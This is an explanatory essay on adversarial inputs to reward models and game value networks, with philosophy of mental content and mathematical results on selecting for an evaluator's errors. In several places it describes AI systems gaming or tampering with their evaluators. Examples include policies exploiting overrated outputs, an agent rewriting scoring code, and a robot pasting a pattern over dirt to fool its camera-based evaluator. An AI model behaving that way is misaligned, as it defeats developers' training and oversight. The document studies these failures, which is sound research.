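# Adversarial inputs to learned reward models and value networks: when a misperception becomes a misvaluation

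## Learned evaluators and how they can be fooled

A reward model is a neural network that reads a request and an answer and returns a single score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train chatbots. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested the model that ranked first on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 by having it score answers to a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. An answer by OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30.63, while a jumble of programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages scored 43.75.

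A learned evaluator is a network that scores how good something is. Reward models are one kind. Another is the value network in a game-playing program, which estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position. A third is the AI judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. All three usually give sensible scores, but researchers have found inputs that make each kind give absurd ones.

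### How a reward model learns from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People can usually say which of two answers they prefer, though, and a reward model turns a large pile of such verdicts into a score. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, borrows a model of paired comparisons from the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, the chance that a rater prefers A is

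P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance that a rater prefers it. A gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance, and a gap of 4 about 98%. Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, and the score of 43.75 means nothing on its own. But the gibberish scored 13.12 higher than GPT-5's answer, which the formula converts to odds of roughly 500,000 to 1 that a rater would prefer the gibberish.

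To build the network, engineers usually take an existing language model, which converts text into long lists of numbers, and attach a small layer that converts the last list into one score. They then use the rated pairs to adjust the weights, reducing the loss −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer). This loss is about 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, which leads to a larger correction.

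The loss depends on the scores only through the pairs in the training data. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the family of reward models that includes the one in the gibberish case on 26 million pairs selected from a pool of 40 million, using only the Bradley-Terry loss. People verified a small part of the labels, and language models supplied most of the rest. Presumably, very few of these pairs compare a decent story with a page of programming terms. The loss doesn't specify what such a page should score, so the network extrapolates. Even on ordinary text, the benchmarks are a rough guide. Liu and colleagues found that as open reward models climbed from about 80 to above 90 on the original RewardBench, their results elsewhere did not reliably improve.

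Developers use the score in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward for a policy (the part of a system that writes the answers or chooses the actions), and training shifts the policy towards whatever scores well. Lambert describes the reward model in this role as a proxy objective, a stand-in for what developers care about.

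### How a value network learns from games

Value networks learn from results where reward models learn from opinions. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. Its network takes a position and returns a list p of probabilities over moves, together with a value v between −1 and 1. The program plays against itself, and when a game ends the rules settle the outcome z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

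(z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term pulls the value towards the actual result. If the network valued a side's position at 0.6 (an 80% chance of winning, in a game without draws) and that side lost, the term is 2.56. The second term pulls the move probabilities towards π, the choices the program arrived at after looking ahead. The third keeps the weights small. The updated network then plays the next batch of games.

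AlphaZero uses tree search to look ahead, simulating many continuations before each move. At each position, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, to which the network assigns a high probability, and that have led to positions with a high average value. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search includes that value in the averages for the moves that led there. The program then picks its move based on how often the simulations chose each one.

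Search can therefore correct a network's initial error. For example, the network may miss a capture in one position but detect it once the search has looked two moves ahead. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that with unlimited simulations, the program would always find the best move, whatever the network's faults. Real programs can run only a limited number of simulations, and the network's outputs determine how these are divided among moves. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, against 70 million for the conventional engine Stockfish, and won by searching more selectively. But a selective search may give a strong move hardly any simulations if the network assigns it a tiny probability.

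Such a network's knowledge is also narrow. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well, even though the design is the same. Even within one game, self-play mainly produces positions that two copies of the same program tend to reach. The network has to extrapolate to value positions far from those, much as a reward model does when it scores gibberish.

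Value networks and reward models differ in what their scores are supposed to track and can be checked against. For a Go program's value network, this is the result of the game, which the rules determine, whereas for a reward model it is the considered judgement of raters, which no set of rules can compute.

### Adversarial inputs

In the familiar example of a fooled image-recognition network, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered the pixels in a photograph of a panda by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*). A human viewer cannot tell the altered picture from the original. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the classifier's output went from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

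In Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation, many pixel changes too small to see add up to one large change in the output. For example, a unit in a network might add up 150,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.007 in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5. If the direction of each change is random instead, the contributions nearly cancel, and the sum typically shifts by about 0.03. A real classifier has many layers, so the attacker uses the gradient to find which way to push each pixel to increase the error, then pushes all of them at once.

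Random inputs show how an adversarial input differs from an unusual one. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger. Reward models show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues also gave their reward model sequences of random tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write). These averaged −3.42, against 17.48 for GPT-5's answers, and no random sequence scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same request. The model therefore gives most nonsense low scores, and the nonsense that scores high is found by searching for it.

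An input can fool a classifier without resembling a normal input, although many definitions of adversarial inputs require that resemblance. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used simulated evolution to generate images, keeping at each step the variant that an image classifier labelled most confidently. The resulting patterns and television static meant nothing to people, but the classifier labelled them as familiar objects, often with over 99% confidence. When they retrained a digit-reading network to reject such images, the same procedure found new ones that fooled it.

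Inputs that are simply hard should also be excluded. In some Go problems, the best move is so surprising that a strong program gives it almost no probability. Lan and colleagues do not count these as adversarial, because amateurs also find the program's choice reasonable, even after seeing the answer. Their test requires that the program handle the original position correctly, that it go wrong after a change that makes no difference to the game, and that a much weaker player be able to confirm both. In the sense that covers all of these cases, an adversarial input is one found by searching for inputs that the network gets badly wrong, and the revealing examples are those that a beginner would get right.

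### Who does the searching

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines adversarial examples as inputs that "an attacker has intentionally designed" to cause a mistake. This definition is too narrow for learned evaluators, because a search can find inputs that fool them without an attacker or any intent to fool them.

Outside attackers also exist, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies them by what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Black-box access was enough for the gibberish attack. An opponent who plays strange moves to confuse a Go program is also an outside attacker.

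A policy in training can arrive at the same inputs without anyone intending it. Training raises the probability of whatever scores well, so it reinforces an answer that the reward model overrates just as it would a good one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues more generally that when a helper network supplies the training signal, the main system is trained in part to exploit the helper. The "adversary" may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the routine procedure for adjusting weights. The policy doesn't need to represent the evaluator or want to deceive it. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the policy's starting behaviour, which limits how far the search goes.

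A planner searches over its own options each time it makes a choice. Best-of-N sampling is the simplest version, and tree search is a more elaborate one. An option can rank first because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the more options there are, the more chances the evaluator has to overrate one. AlphaZero averages values over many positions, which reduces the effect of a single extreme value but helps less when the network repeats a mistake all along a branch.

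These differences affect what we can conclude from a successful attack. An outsider who finds an absurd input that scores highly has shown that the evaluator has a weak spot, but not that the system's own training or planning would ever reach it. That depends on how strongly the system optimizes the score and how common such weak spots are among the inputs it explores.

### Fooled judgement and tampered scores

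A system can also get an undeserved score when the evaluator's judgement is sound. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses a toy grid in which an agent earns points for pushing diamonds into a goal area and loses points for rocks. If the agent rewrote the scoring code to always return the maximum, it would be tampering with the reward function. The paper describes a second kind of tampering, in which the agent corrupts the function's input. It explicitly excludes "gaming", in which the agent collects unintended reward from a function it has not tampered with.

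*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes the same distinction between gaming and tampering, and lists a reward model's vulnerability to adversarial inputs as one source of gaming. A better reward model would in principle prevent gaming but not tampering, which bypasses or changes the model.

The cases at issue are those in which the evaluator receives its full input, runs as built, and still returns a score that no sensible person would give. Tampering with code, stored scores or sensors is a separate problem. The two are easy to separate for text. In the gibberish case, the reward model received the whole answer, with nothing hidden or faked. They are harder to separate when the evaluator works through a camera. If a cleaning robot sticks a printed pattern on a dirty floor and its evaluator then scores the floor as spotless, the robot has both interfered with the incoming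 information and exploited a flaw in how the network processes images.

The puzzle in these cases is where the fault lies. Suppose an agent's task is to feed pandas. Someone alters the camera image of a panda so that the classifier labels it "gibbon", and the agent withholds the bamboo. The agent has misperceived the panda, but it still wants pandas fed. Its goal is in a separate part of the system, and it delivers the bamboo once the label is right.

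That defence is not obviously available for a fooled evaluator, because the fooled part is the one that ranks outcomes. Training and best-of-N selection follow the reward model's score directly, with no further component that ranks outcomes. The network may in effect have represented the jumble as a splendid story while ranking splendid stories properly, which would be a misperception. Or it may have represented the jumble accurately enough and given jumbles of that sort a high score, which would be a misvaluation. Whether the high score is an error at all depends on what the score is supposed to track, which is disputed. The model maps text to a number, and nothing in the training procedure marks a boundary between establishing what the answer is and deciding how good it is. Misperception and misvaluation both fit a score of 43.75, so choosing between them takes evidence beyond the score.

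## Telling a mistaken perception from a mistaken valuation

Suppose that an evaluator works in two stages. A function f turns the input x into a description, and a function v scores that description, so that the whole network computes

V(x) = v(f(x))

A misperception is then an error in f, and a misvaluation is an error in v. The difficulty is that many different pairs of f and v produce the same V. Take any invertible relabelling T, meaning a rule that replaces every description with another and can run backwards. Let the new first stage be T∘f (describe, then relabel) and the new second stage v∘T⁻¹ (undo the relabelling, then score). The relabelling cancels:

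(v∘T⁻¹)((T∘f)(x)) = v(T⁻¹(T(f(x)))) = v(f(x)) = V(x)

Both pairs give every input the same score, including inputs that nobody has tried, so we can't tell the pairs apart from scores alone, however many we collect. In an ordinary reward model, for example, the last layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a list of weights w and adds up the products, so the score is w·h. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves the score of every text unchanged.

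A machine that collects cut glass and leaves diamonds behind may identify both correctly and assign a higher value to glass, or it may assign a higher value to diamonds but have the two internal labels swapped. The swapped labels may be just odd notation, since a label that always responds to glass arguably means "glass", but that conclusion depends on a theory of what internal labels mean.

A harder case involves no crossed labels. Developers want an agent to score a scene by the number of diamonds in it. The agent gives 3 to a scene with three diamonds and 5 to a scene with five pieces of cut glass. It may be mistaking glass for diamond (a misperception), in which case f passes v a single count that includes the glass, and v correctly scores that count as diamonds. Or it may recognise the glass but value it as much as diamond (a misvaluation), in which case f passes v separate counts of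 diamonds and glass, and v adds them. Either way, a scene with d diamonds and g pieces of glass scores d + g.

Testing more scenes won't distinguish the two accounts, because both predict the same output for every scene. They differ on what happens inside the agent. The mistaken agent loses the difference between glass and diamond at the description stage, while the agent with odd tastes keeps it. But anyone who looks inside also has to decide where f ends and v begins, and the formula allows some silly answers. The whole network could count as f, with "worth 5" as its description and a v that merely repeats the number, or it could count as v, scoring raw pixels.

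### The disjunction problem

Philosophers of mind have argued about a close relative of this puzzle since the 1980s. They want to explain how a brain state can be about something, and how it can still be wrong. The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known objection to Jerry Fodor. Suppose the same pattern of neural activity occurs when a person sees a dog and when they see a fox in poor light. The person seems to have mistaken the fox for a dog, but if the state means whatever causes it, it means "dog or fox", and the person was right. Any apparent mistake can be counted as correct in the same way. This is the disjunction problem, and "diamond or cut glass" is an instance of it.

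The proposed solutions differ on how to classify a fooled evaluator. One holds that a state's meaning depends only on what causes it under normal conditions. On this view, a reward model's scores for ordinary answers fix what a high score means, so a high score for gibberish is a mistake. Fodor asked why a state should mean the same thing in all conditions. The causal facts alone don't rule out that it could mean "dog" in good light and "dog or fox" in bad light.

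Fred Dretske's proposal seems well suited to machine learning, although it predates modern networks. While a teacher trains a creature to respond to dogs, an internal symbol acquires the function of indicating dogs, and if a fox triggers the symbol after training, that is an error. Fodor objected that a fox shown just before the end of training would also have triggered it, so the creature may have learned "dog or fox", and only the teacher's intention rules that out. Appealing to that intention is circular for a philosopher trying to explain where meaning comes from. Engineers can appeal to it, since developers do intend something. But this makes the score wrong by the developers' standard, and it doesn't follow that the network itself has a correct aim and a faulty perception.

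Fodor's own solution is asymmetric dependence. Foxes set off the "dog" symbol only because dogs do, so breaking the link from dogs would also break the link from foxes, but not the other way round. If cut glass scores well because it looks like diamond, its score would count as an error on this theory. It is less clear whether a high score for gibberish would. Critics of Fodor pointed out that a well-placed electrode could set off the same neurons whether or not dogs could, which violates the condition. The high-scoring gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found resembles the electrode more than the fox. Nobody would confuse it with a good story, and its score may not depend on good stories scoring well. If it doesn't, Fodor's condition isn't met, and the score would not count as an error on his theory.

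In teleological theories, whether a mechanism has made an error depends on its function, which usually means the effects that led natural selection to preserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that steer by tiny internal magnets. The magnets normally pull the bacteria down to oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive, but someone holding a bar magnet above them can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, the bacteria have made an error, but if it is to indicate the local magnetic field, the magnets worked perfectly.

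The theorists disagree in the same way about frogs, which snap at small, dark, moving things. Ruth Millikan holds that the frog's visual state means "frog food", because the frog's feeding system benefited in the past only when food was there. A frog that snaps at an inedible speck has therefore misrepresented it. Karen Neander holds that the state means something like "small, dark, moving thing", because selection made the visual system respond to those features. On her theory, the frog saw the speck correctly. Her theory still allows for error, for example when a brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand.

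The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented a case that is close to an adversarial attack. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red. These kimu enjoy seeing red, so they climb the nearest hill each morning to watch the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. If someone then plants a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu eagerly walk over to it. Millikan accepts that on her theory their inner state means "fewer snorf this way", so they have misperceived the danger. Pietroski says they correctly see red and like it. Millikan and Pietroski can agree on everything the kimu do and how they evolved, yet disagree about whether they have made a perceptual mistake. A reward model can be described in the same two ways if its training favoured certain features of text because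 they tended to accompany answers that raters liked.

On David Papineau's theory, misperception is the more natural verdict because the theory first determines what an agent wants, then uses that to determine what it believes. A desire is for whatever effect led selection to favour it, and the accompanying belief is true if the world is such that the resulting action will satisfy the desire. If training favoured an agent's desire because it brought in diamonds, the desire is for diamonds, and an agent that goes after glass does so because of a false belief. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau treats monkeys' alarm calls similarly. Monkeys run into trees at one call and look up at another, and each call is true when the response it prompts is the one that helps the monkey survive.

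None of these theories has won general agreement. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts fail to settle the indeterminacy, and offers a new teleological one. In *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, Mendelovici (2012) argues that theories that tie meaning to what a state tracks have trouble allowing for states that are wrong in the same way every time, as colour experience would be if objects had no colours. The same worry applies to a network with a stable blind spot.

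A simple evaluator may also have no division between describing and directing. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list that doesn't match what is in the bag. The mistake is in the list if it is an inventory, but in the bag if it is a shopping list. Millikan argues that some representations do both jobs at once. A hen's food call tells her chicks that there is food here and also to come and eat, and a chick can act on it directly, without combining a separate belief and desire. In her view such signals are more primitive than either pure descriptions or pure directives. A reward model's score might be one of them, since it predicts what raters will prefer and also steers the policy. Asking whether an error in the score is one of perception or valuation would then be like asking whether a chick that runs to an empty patch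 of ground has a false belief or a bad desire. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that the core assumptions of teleosemantics would give every representation this double character, which undermines a main reason for singling out the simple ones.

### Preferences and mistakes in behaviour

We can't infer what a system wants just by choosing the simplest explanation of everything it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed why in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, using the example of an AI that watches a person to learn what the person wants. Because people make mistakes, the AI has to infer both a reward function R, which captures what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and limitations. A pair (p, R) fits the person's policy π if p(R) =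 π.

The AI in their proof already knows the person's policy π perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation. Every possible reward function still fits π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that absurd explanations of a person's behavior are very simple when measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. A preference for simple explanations, which usually eliminates absurd ones, therefore doesn't eliminate these. One explanation is that the person wants nothing and behaves as they do regardless. Another is that they are perfectly rational and want, in each situation, exactly the action they take. A third is that they are perfectly anti-rational and want the reverse of everything they do. A short program can build each of these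 from π, the person's policy. Any explanation that fits must itself produce π, so none can be much simpler than π, and the absurd ones are close to that limit.

The same method makes a preference indistinguishable from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that treats R as p would treat −R. The minus signs cancel, as T and T⁻¹ did, so −p(−R) = p(R). The pair (−p, −R) therefore fits exactly as well as (p, R) and is about equally complex. Someone who competently pursues a thing they love behaves just like someone who hates that thing, tries to avoid it, and gets it wrong every time.

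Program length depends on the programming language, and these results hold only for languages in which a few basic operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it needs so much detail. For example, it would have to specify how far an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The tie between a reward function and its negative doesn't depend on this conjecture.

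If the AI makes no assumptions about the planner, then whatever it does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half of the worst possible. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) discusses the same underdetermination for an AI that builds its own version of a person's value function from behaviour.

People still tell each other's mistakes from their preferences, and often agree on which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Nearly everyone would call the gibberish score a mistake, surely in part because nobody builds a reward model to find gibberish. That is a safe assumption about the developers, but applying it to the network is a further step, because the network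 was trained only to rank the training pairs correctly, which left its scores for other inputs unspecified.

### Values over a model of the world

In the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth asks what a value function takes as its input. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the patterns of light on their retinas. They infer these things from their senses, so their values are functions of variables in their own models of the world. But they also care about the actual state of these things, as when someone who hopes a missing friend is happy wants the friend to be happy, not just to believe it.

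Wentworth works with an idealised agent that chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function u over such variables. For this agent, perceiving and valuing are clearly separate. The function f estimates the variables, v is u, and an input that produces a false estimate causes a misperception. One of the essay's examples resembles how raters train a reward model. An AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is happening, but the pictures don't show it. The person therefore ranks that world level with a peaceful one, and the AI may learn that mass killing is acceptable if it stays out of the news. The person's values are fine, but the ranking doesn't reflect them. Raters can likewise give rankings that don't reflect their values when an answer's errors are well hidden.

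The distinction between mistaken perception and mistaken valuation can't always be drawn clearly, though. A person may value the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing could satisfy or frustrate that value, and the person will never get better evidence about the ghosts' mood. A learned evaluator might likewise depend on an internal variable that matches nothing outside its training data. For such a variable, it isn't clear what it would mean to describe a new input correctly, and therefore what it would mean to misperceive it.

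### Whether a value system can be wrong

Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, argued in a 2018 post that human values probably have adversarial inputs too. Machine-learning systems go wrong on inputs unlike those they learned from, and Dai saw no reason to expect human value functions to differ. An AI that sincerely tried to discover what people most want could end up searching for situations they overvalue. It might find new addictions, or moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

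A commenter asked what this could mean. An image classifier is wrong when its label disagrees with human judgement or the facts, but a value system has no outside standard to disagree with, because it is itself the standard when aligning an AI. Values may be inconsistent or change over time, but those seem to be different problems. Dai replied that a person's values probably make sense only in a small region of possible situations and behave more or less randomly outside it, and that it doesn't seem right to treat the random part as what the person really values.

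The commenter replied that final values are arbitrary by nature, since a value held for some further reason would not be final. The commenter also expected to be indifferent between two utterly alien situations, and thought that anyone who talked them into a preference would probably be changing their beliefs. Finally, the commenter asked by what standard a value system would be wrong if it ranked alien situations at random.

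Dai answered the charge of arbitrariness by saying that arbitrariness comes in degrees. Values that someone learned in childhood, or can defend with deep philosophical reasons, seem less arbitrary than values caused by a cosmic ray hitting the brain, and random extrapolation is more like the cosmic ray. Dai's reply to the missing standard was that philosophical reasoning might show that there is a right way to extend values to new situations. This is more a hope than an answer, since the reasoning would need some standard of its own.

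Dai conceded the most in the reply about alien situations. Dai suggested that values apply to mental models of the world and not directly to physical reality, which is also Wentworth's view. If a situation is too alien, the model-building fails and there is nothing to evaluate. Dai had started with a defect in v, but this reply places the defect in f, at least for these cases. Dai's own example was that many ineffective charities might be adversarial examples for the part of the brain that estimates how much good a donation does. If so, someone who gives to one may have good values but a wrong estimate of the good the donation does.

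Another commenter argued that if people can never recognise the situations in which their values go wrong, the problem is hopeless, and if they can, their complete values were never mistaken. The second conclusion is too hasty, because a person may recognise a mistake only after years of reflection, or after acting on it. An AI that optimises for the person's immediate reaction won't wait for that recognition.

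So far, most of the evidence about people concerns perception. In a talk titled *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) described an experiment in which people saw two images, neither of a cat, and chose the more cat-like one. Subtle changes designed to make image classifiers label an image as a cat shifted people's choices by 2 to 3%.

### What each score has to match

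The commenter's question is easy to answer when the standard lies outside the evaluator. A value network that gives a lost position a 95% chance of winning is wrong whatever its internal labels mean. Self-play complicates this because it trains the network to predict results between copies of the same program, which may regularly win positions that it would lose to a perfect opponent. But whether the standard is play against a copy or against a perfect opponent, it is a fact about results. This makes a game program the easiest case in which to maintain that the system has the right goal. The rules set the goal of winning, and the value network only estimates how likely it is. If f reads the board correctly and v draws the wrong conclusion from it, the result is still a false forecast and doesn't suggest that the program aims to lose. A Go network may misread which stones form a living group,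 or read them correctly and misjudge what follows, but the difference lies in how the forecast failed.

The raters' judgement is a less definite standard for a reward model, because a quick verdict can differ from a considered one and two careful raters can disagree. This doesn't matter for the gibberish, which no rater would hesitate to reject, but it does for an answer that reads well and contains a subtle error. A reward model that scores such an answer highly may be predicting the quick verdict correctly and the considered one wrongly, and people have to decide which verdict they wanted it to predict.

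People dispute whether an agent's final values can be judged by any standard beyond the agent. Someone who holds that its values are whatever its evaluator computes must accept that the diamond agent values glass, and that an overrated input is something the agent likes very much. Someone who thinks an agent can be wrong about its own values must say what would make it wrong, such as a conflict with the purpose of its training, with what it would endorse after reflection, or with an objective morality. The dispute matters in practice for any agent that searches for plans it would rate highly, because its designers need to know whether a bizarre plan with a top rating counts as a success.

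### Three tests

The correction test checks whether the wrong score goes away when the system gets better information or more time to compute. One could turn up the lights, let the agent examine the stones, and see whether the five pieces of glass still score 5. A comment on *Misrepresentation as a barrier for interp part i*, a dialogue about what the parts of a neural network represent, gives a reason for testing this way. The commenter considers a horse detector that also responds to a cow at night, and proposes looking at what the observer predicts. If the observer confidently expects to see a horse under a flashlight, and a cow appears, the observer was wrong. If the observer expected brown fur or black-and-white patches with equal probability, "horse or cow at night" may be what the detector represents.

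A score that drops to zero in good light is therefore fairly strong evidence of misperception, although an agent that wants whatever sparkles in the dark would lose interest too. New information can also change the valuation itself, as Dai's persuasive but wrong arguments would. A score that stays at 5 is harder to interpret. The agent may want glass, or the new information may pass through the same faulty stage, as when a colour-blind person takes a longer look. Tree search has this weakness, because the same network values the positions at the end of each line. An ordinary reward model can't take a longer look, because it has already read the whole answer and scores it in a single pass. Replacing it with an evaluator that reasons before scoring might fix the score for gibberish, but would only show that the replacement is better.

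The localisation test looks for where in the network the error enters. If an early layer has already lost the difference between diamond and glass, the later layers can't use it, which points to misperception. If the difference is still present just before the score is computed, misvaluation is the better explanation. Researchers can look for the difference by training a small classifier on the network's internal activity, though the network may never use the information the classifier reads. A stronger version of the test changes that activity, for example by replacing the internal state for "glass" with the one for "diamond", and checks whether the score and the network's other outputs change as expected.

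This test uses more than scores, but it still faces the disjunction problem. To say that part of the network misrepresented the glass, we have to know what that part represents, and a unit that responds to both the diamond and the glass could be a bad diamond detector or a good detector of shiny stones. Evidence about what the unit does elsewhere in the network, or which objects it responded to during training, may make one label more reasonable. The test could also fail because the network, like Millikan's hen, has no stage that describes without also directing. In that case, no instrument would reveal a boundary between perception and valuation.

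The redescription test compares two inputs that are alike in everything that should affect their scores, such as a Go board and its rotation, or an answer and a rewrite with the same content and quality. If g(x) stands for the relevant facts, the goal is to find a pair with g(x) = g(x′) but V(x) ≠ V(x′). A single clear pair proves that V depends on something besides g. The test is especially useful because nobody needs to know the correct score for either input, only that the two scores should be equal. But it can't show whether the fault is in f, which may represent the two versions differently, or in v, which may score certain wordings higher.

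Passing the test proves little. The diamond agent would pass easily, because rearranging the stones never changes its score and it counts the glass every time. The test also depends on someone's list of what should matter, and for final values that list is part of what people dispute. People don't reliably pass the test. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people assess their own values. If a person's two answers conflict, either at least one is wrong or the person has no settled view, and the order of the questions doesn't show which.

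## Mathematical results on selecting for an evaluator's errors

An evaluator's proxy score for an option can be written as U = V + X, where V is the option's true score and X is the evaluator's error. A system that picks the option with the highest U therefore favours high X as well as high V. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option's true score is expected to be lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

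Let B be the option that is truly best. The winner's estimate is at least as high as B's, and B's estimate is right on average, so the winner's estimate averages at least B's true value. No option is worth more than B, so the winner's true value averages at most B's true value.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, quoted in the wiki entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who trusts it will be disappointed by that much on average. Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, when the true values lie one unit apart, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published.

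### When true scores and errors are both normal

An evaluator usually ranks options that differ in quality. Suppose that each option's proxy score U is the sum of its true score V and an error X, that V and X are independent standard normal variables (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and that a system draws n options and keeps the one with the highest U. U then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so for n = 10 the winning proxy score averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.2. V and X have the same distribution, so the winner's true score and error each average about 1.1. For n = 1,000, the highest standard normal draw averages 3.24, so the winning proxy score averages about 4.6, and the winner's true score and error each average about 2.3.

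On average, half of the winning score is therefore error, however many options the system draws. But the true score keeps rising with n, so searching harder does no harm. A system that could measure V directly would get 3.24 from a thousand options, and the noisy evaluator still captures about 71% of that gain. The curse in this case is that the evaluator overestimates the option it selects, scoring it 4.6 when its true score is 2.3.

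Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy that shrinks each estimate towards the value expected before seeing it. If the error has variance s², the best guess of V given U is U / (1 + s²). With s = 1 this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 2 with s = 1 shrinks to 1, while a score of 6 with s = 3 shrinks to 0.6 and drops behind it. An ordinary reward model returns only a single number for each input, whether a decent story or a page of gibberish, so its output doesn't show which scores should be shrunk more. Its errors are presumably much larger on the gibberish.

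### Heavy-tailed errors

The even split depends on how rare very large normal values are. When V and X are both normal, a total of 10 most likely comes from about 5 of each. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. For example, suppose that chance is 1/x³ for x above 1. One option in 8,000 then has an error above 20, whereas only about one in a billion has a standard normal true score above 6. Nearly every option with a proxy score above 20 will therefore have an ordinary true score and a very large error.

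Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error X is independent of the true score V and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true score among options whose evaluator score U exceeds a threshold t approaches the average over all options as t grows. In the limit, selecting for high U is therefore no better on average than picking at random.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines a case where true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the evaluator's error has a power-law tail. As selection by proxy score became stricter, the average true score of the selected options rose at first, then dropped sharply towards its starting level. Among the options with the highest proxy scores, proxy score and true score were negatively correlated.

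That reversal happens because, when errors follow a power law, an option that needs a larger error to clear the bar tends to overshoot it by more. In one of their cases, an error known to exceed x averages about 1.67x. Suppose the bar is a proxy score of 10. Options truly worth 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that clear the bar have an average proxy score of about 16.7. Options truly worth 1 need an error of only 9, and those that clear the bar average about 16, so the worthless options that get through outscore the better ones on average.

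El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on safe selection for errors of this kind. If proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.99 over all options, keeping less than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If true scores instead have a heavier tail than the errors, extreme proxy scores mostly reflect high true scores, and the evaluator becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

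Developers might hope that the usual penalty on drift will contain such errors. They measure a policy's drift from its starting behaviour by the KL divergence

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q is the starting distribution over answers and P the trained one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that when proxy scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy score by any amount at a KL cost as close to zero as one likes.

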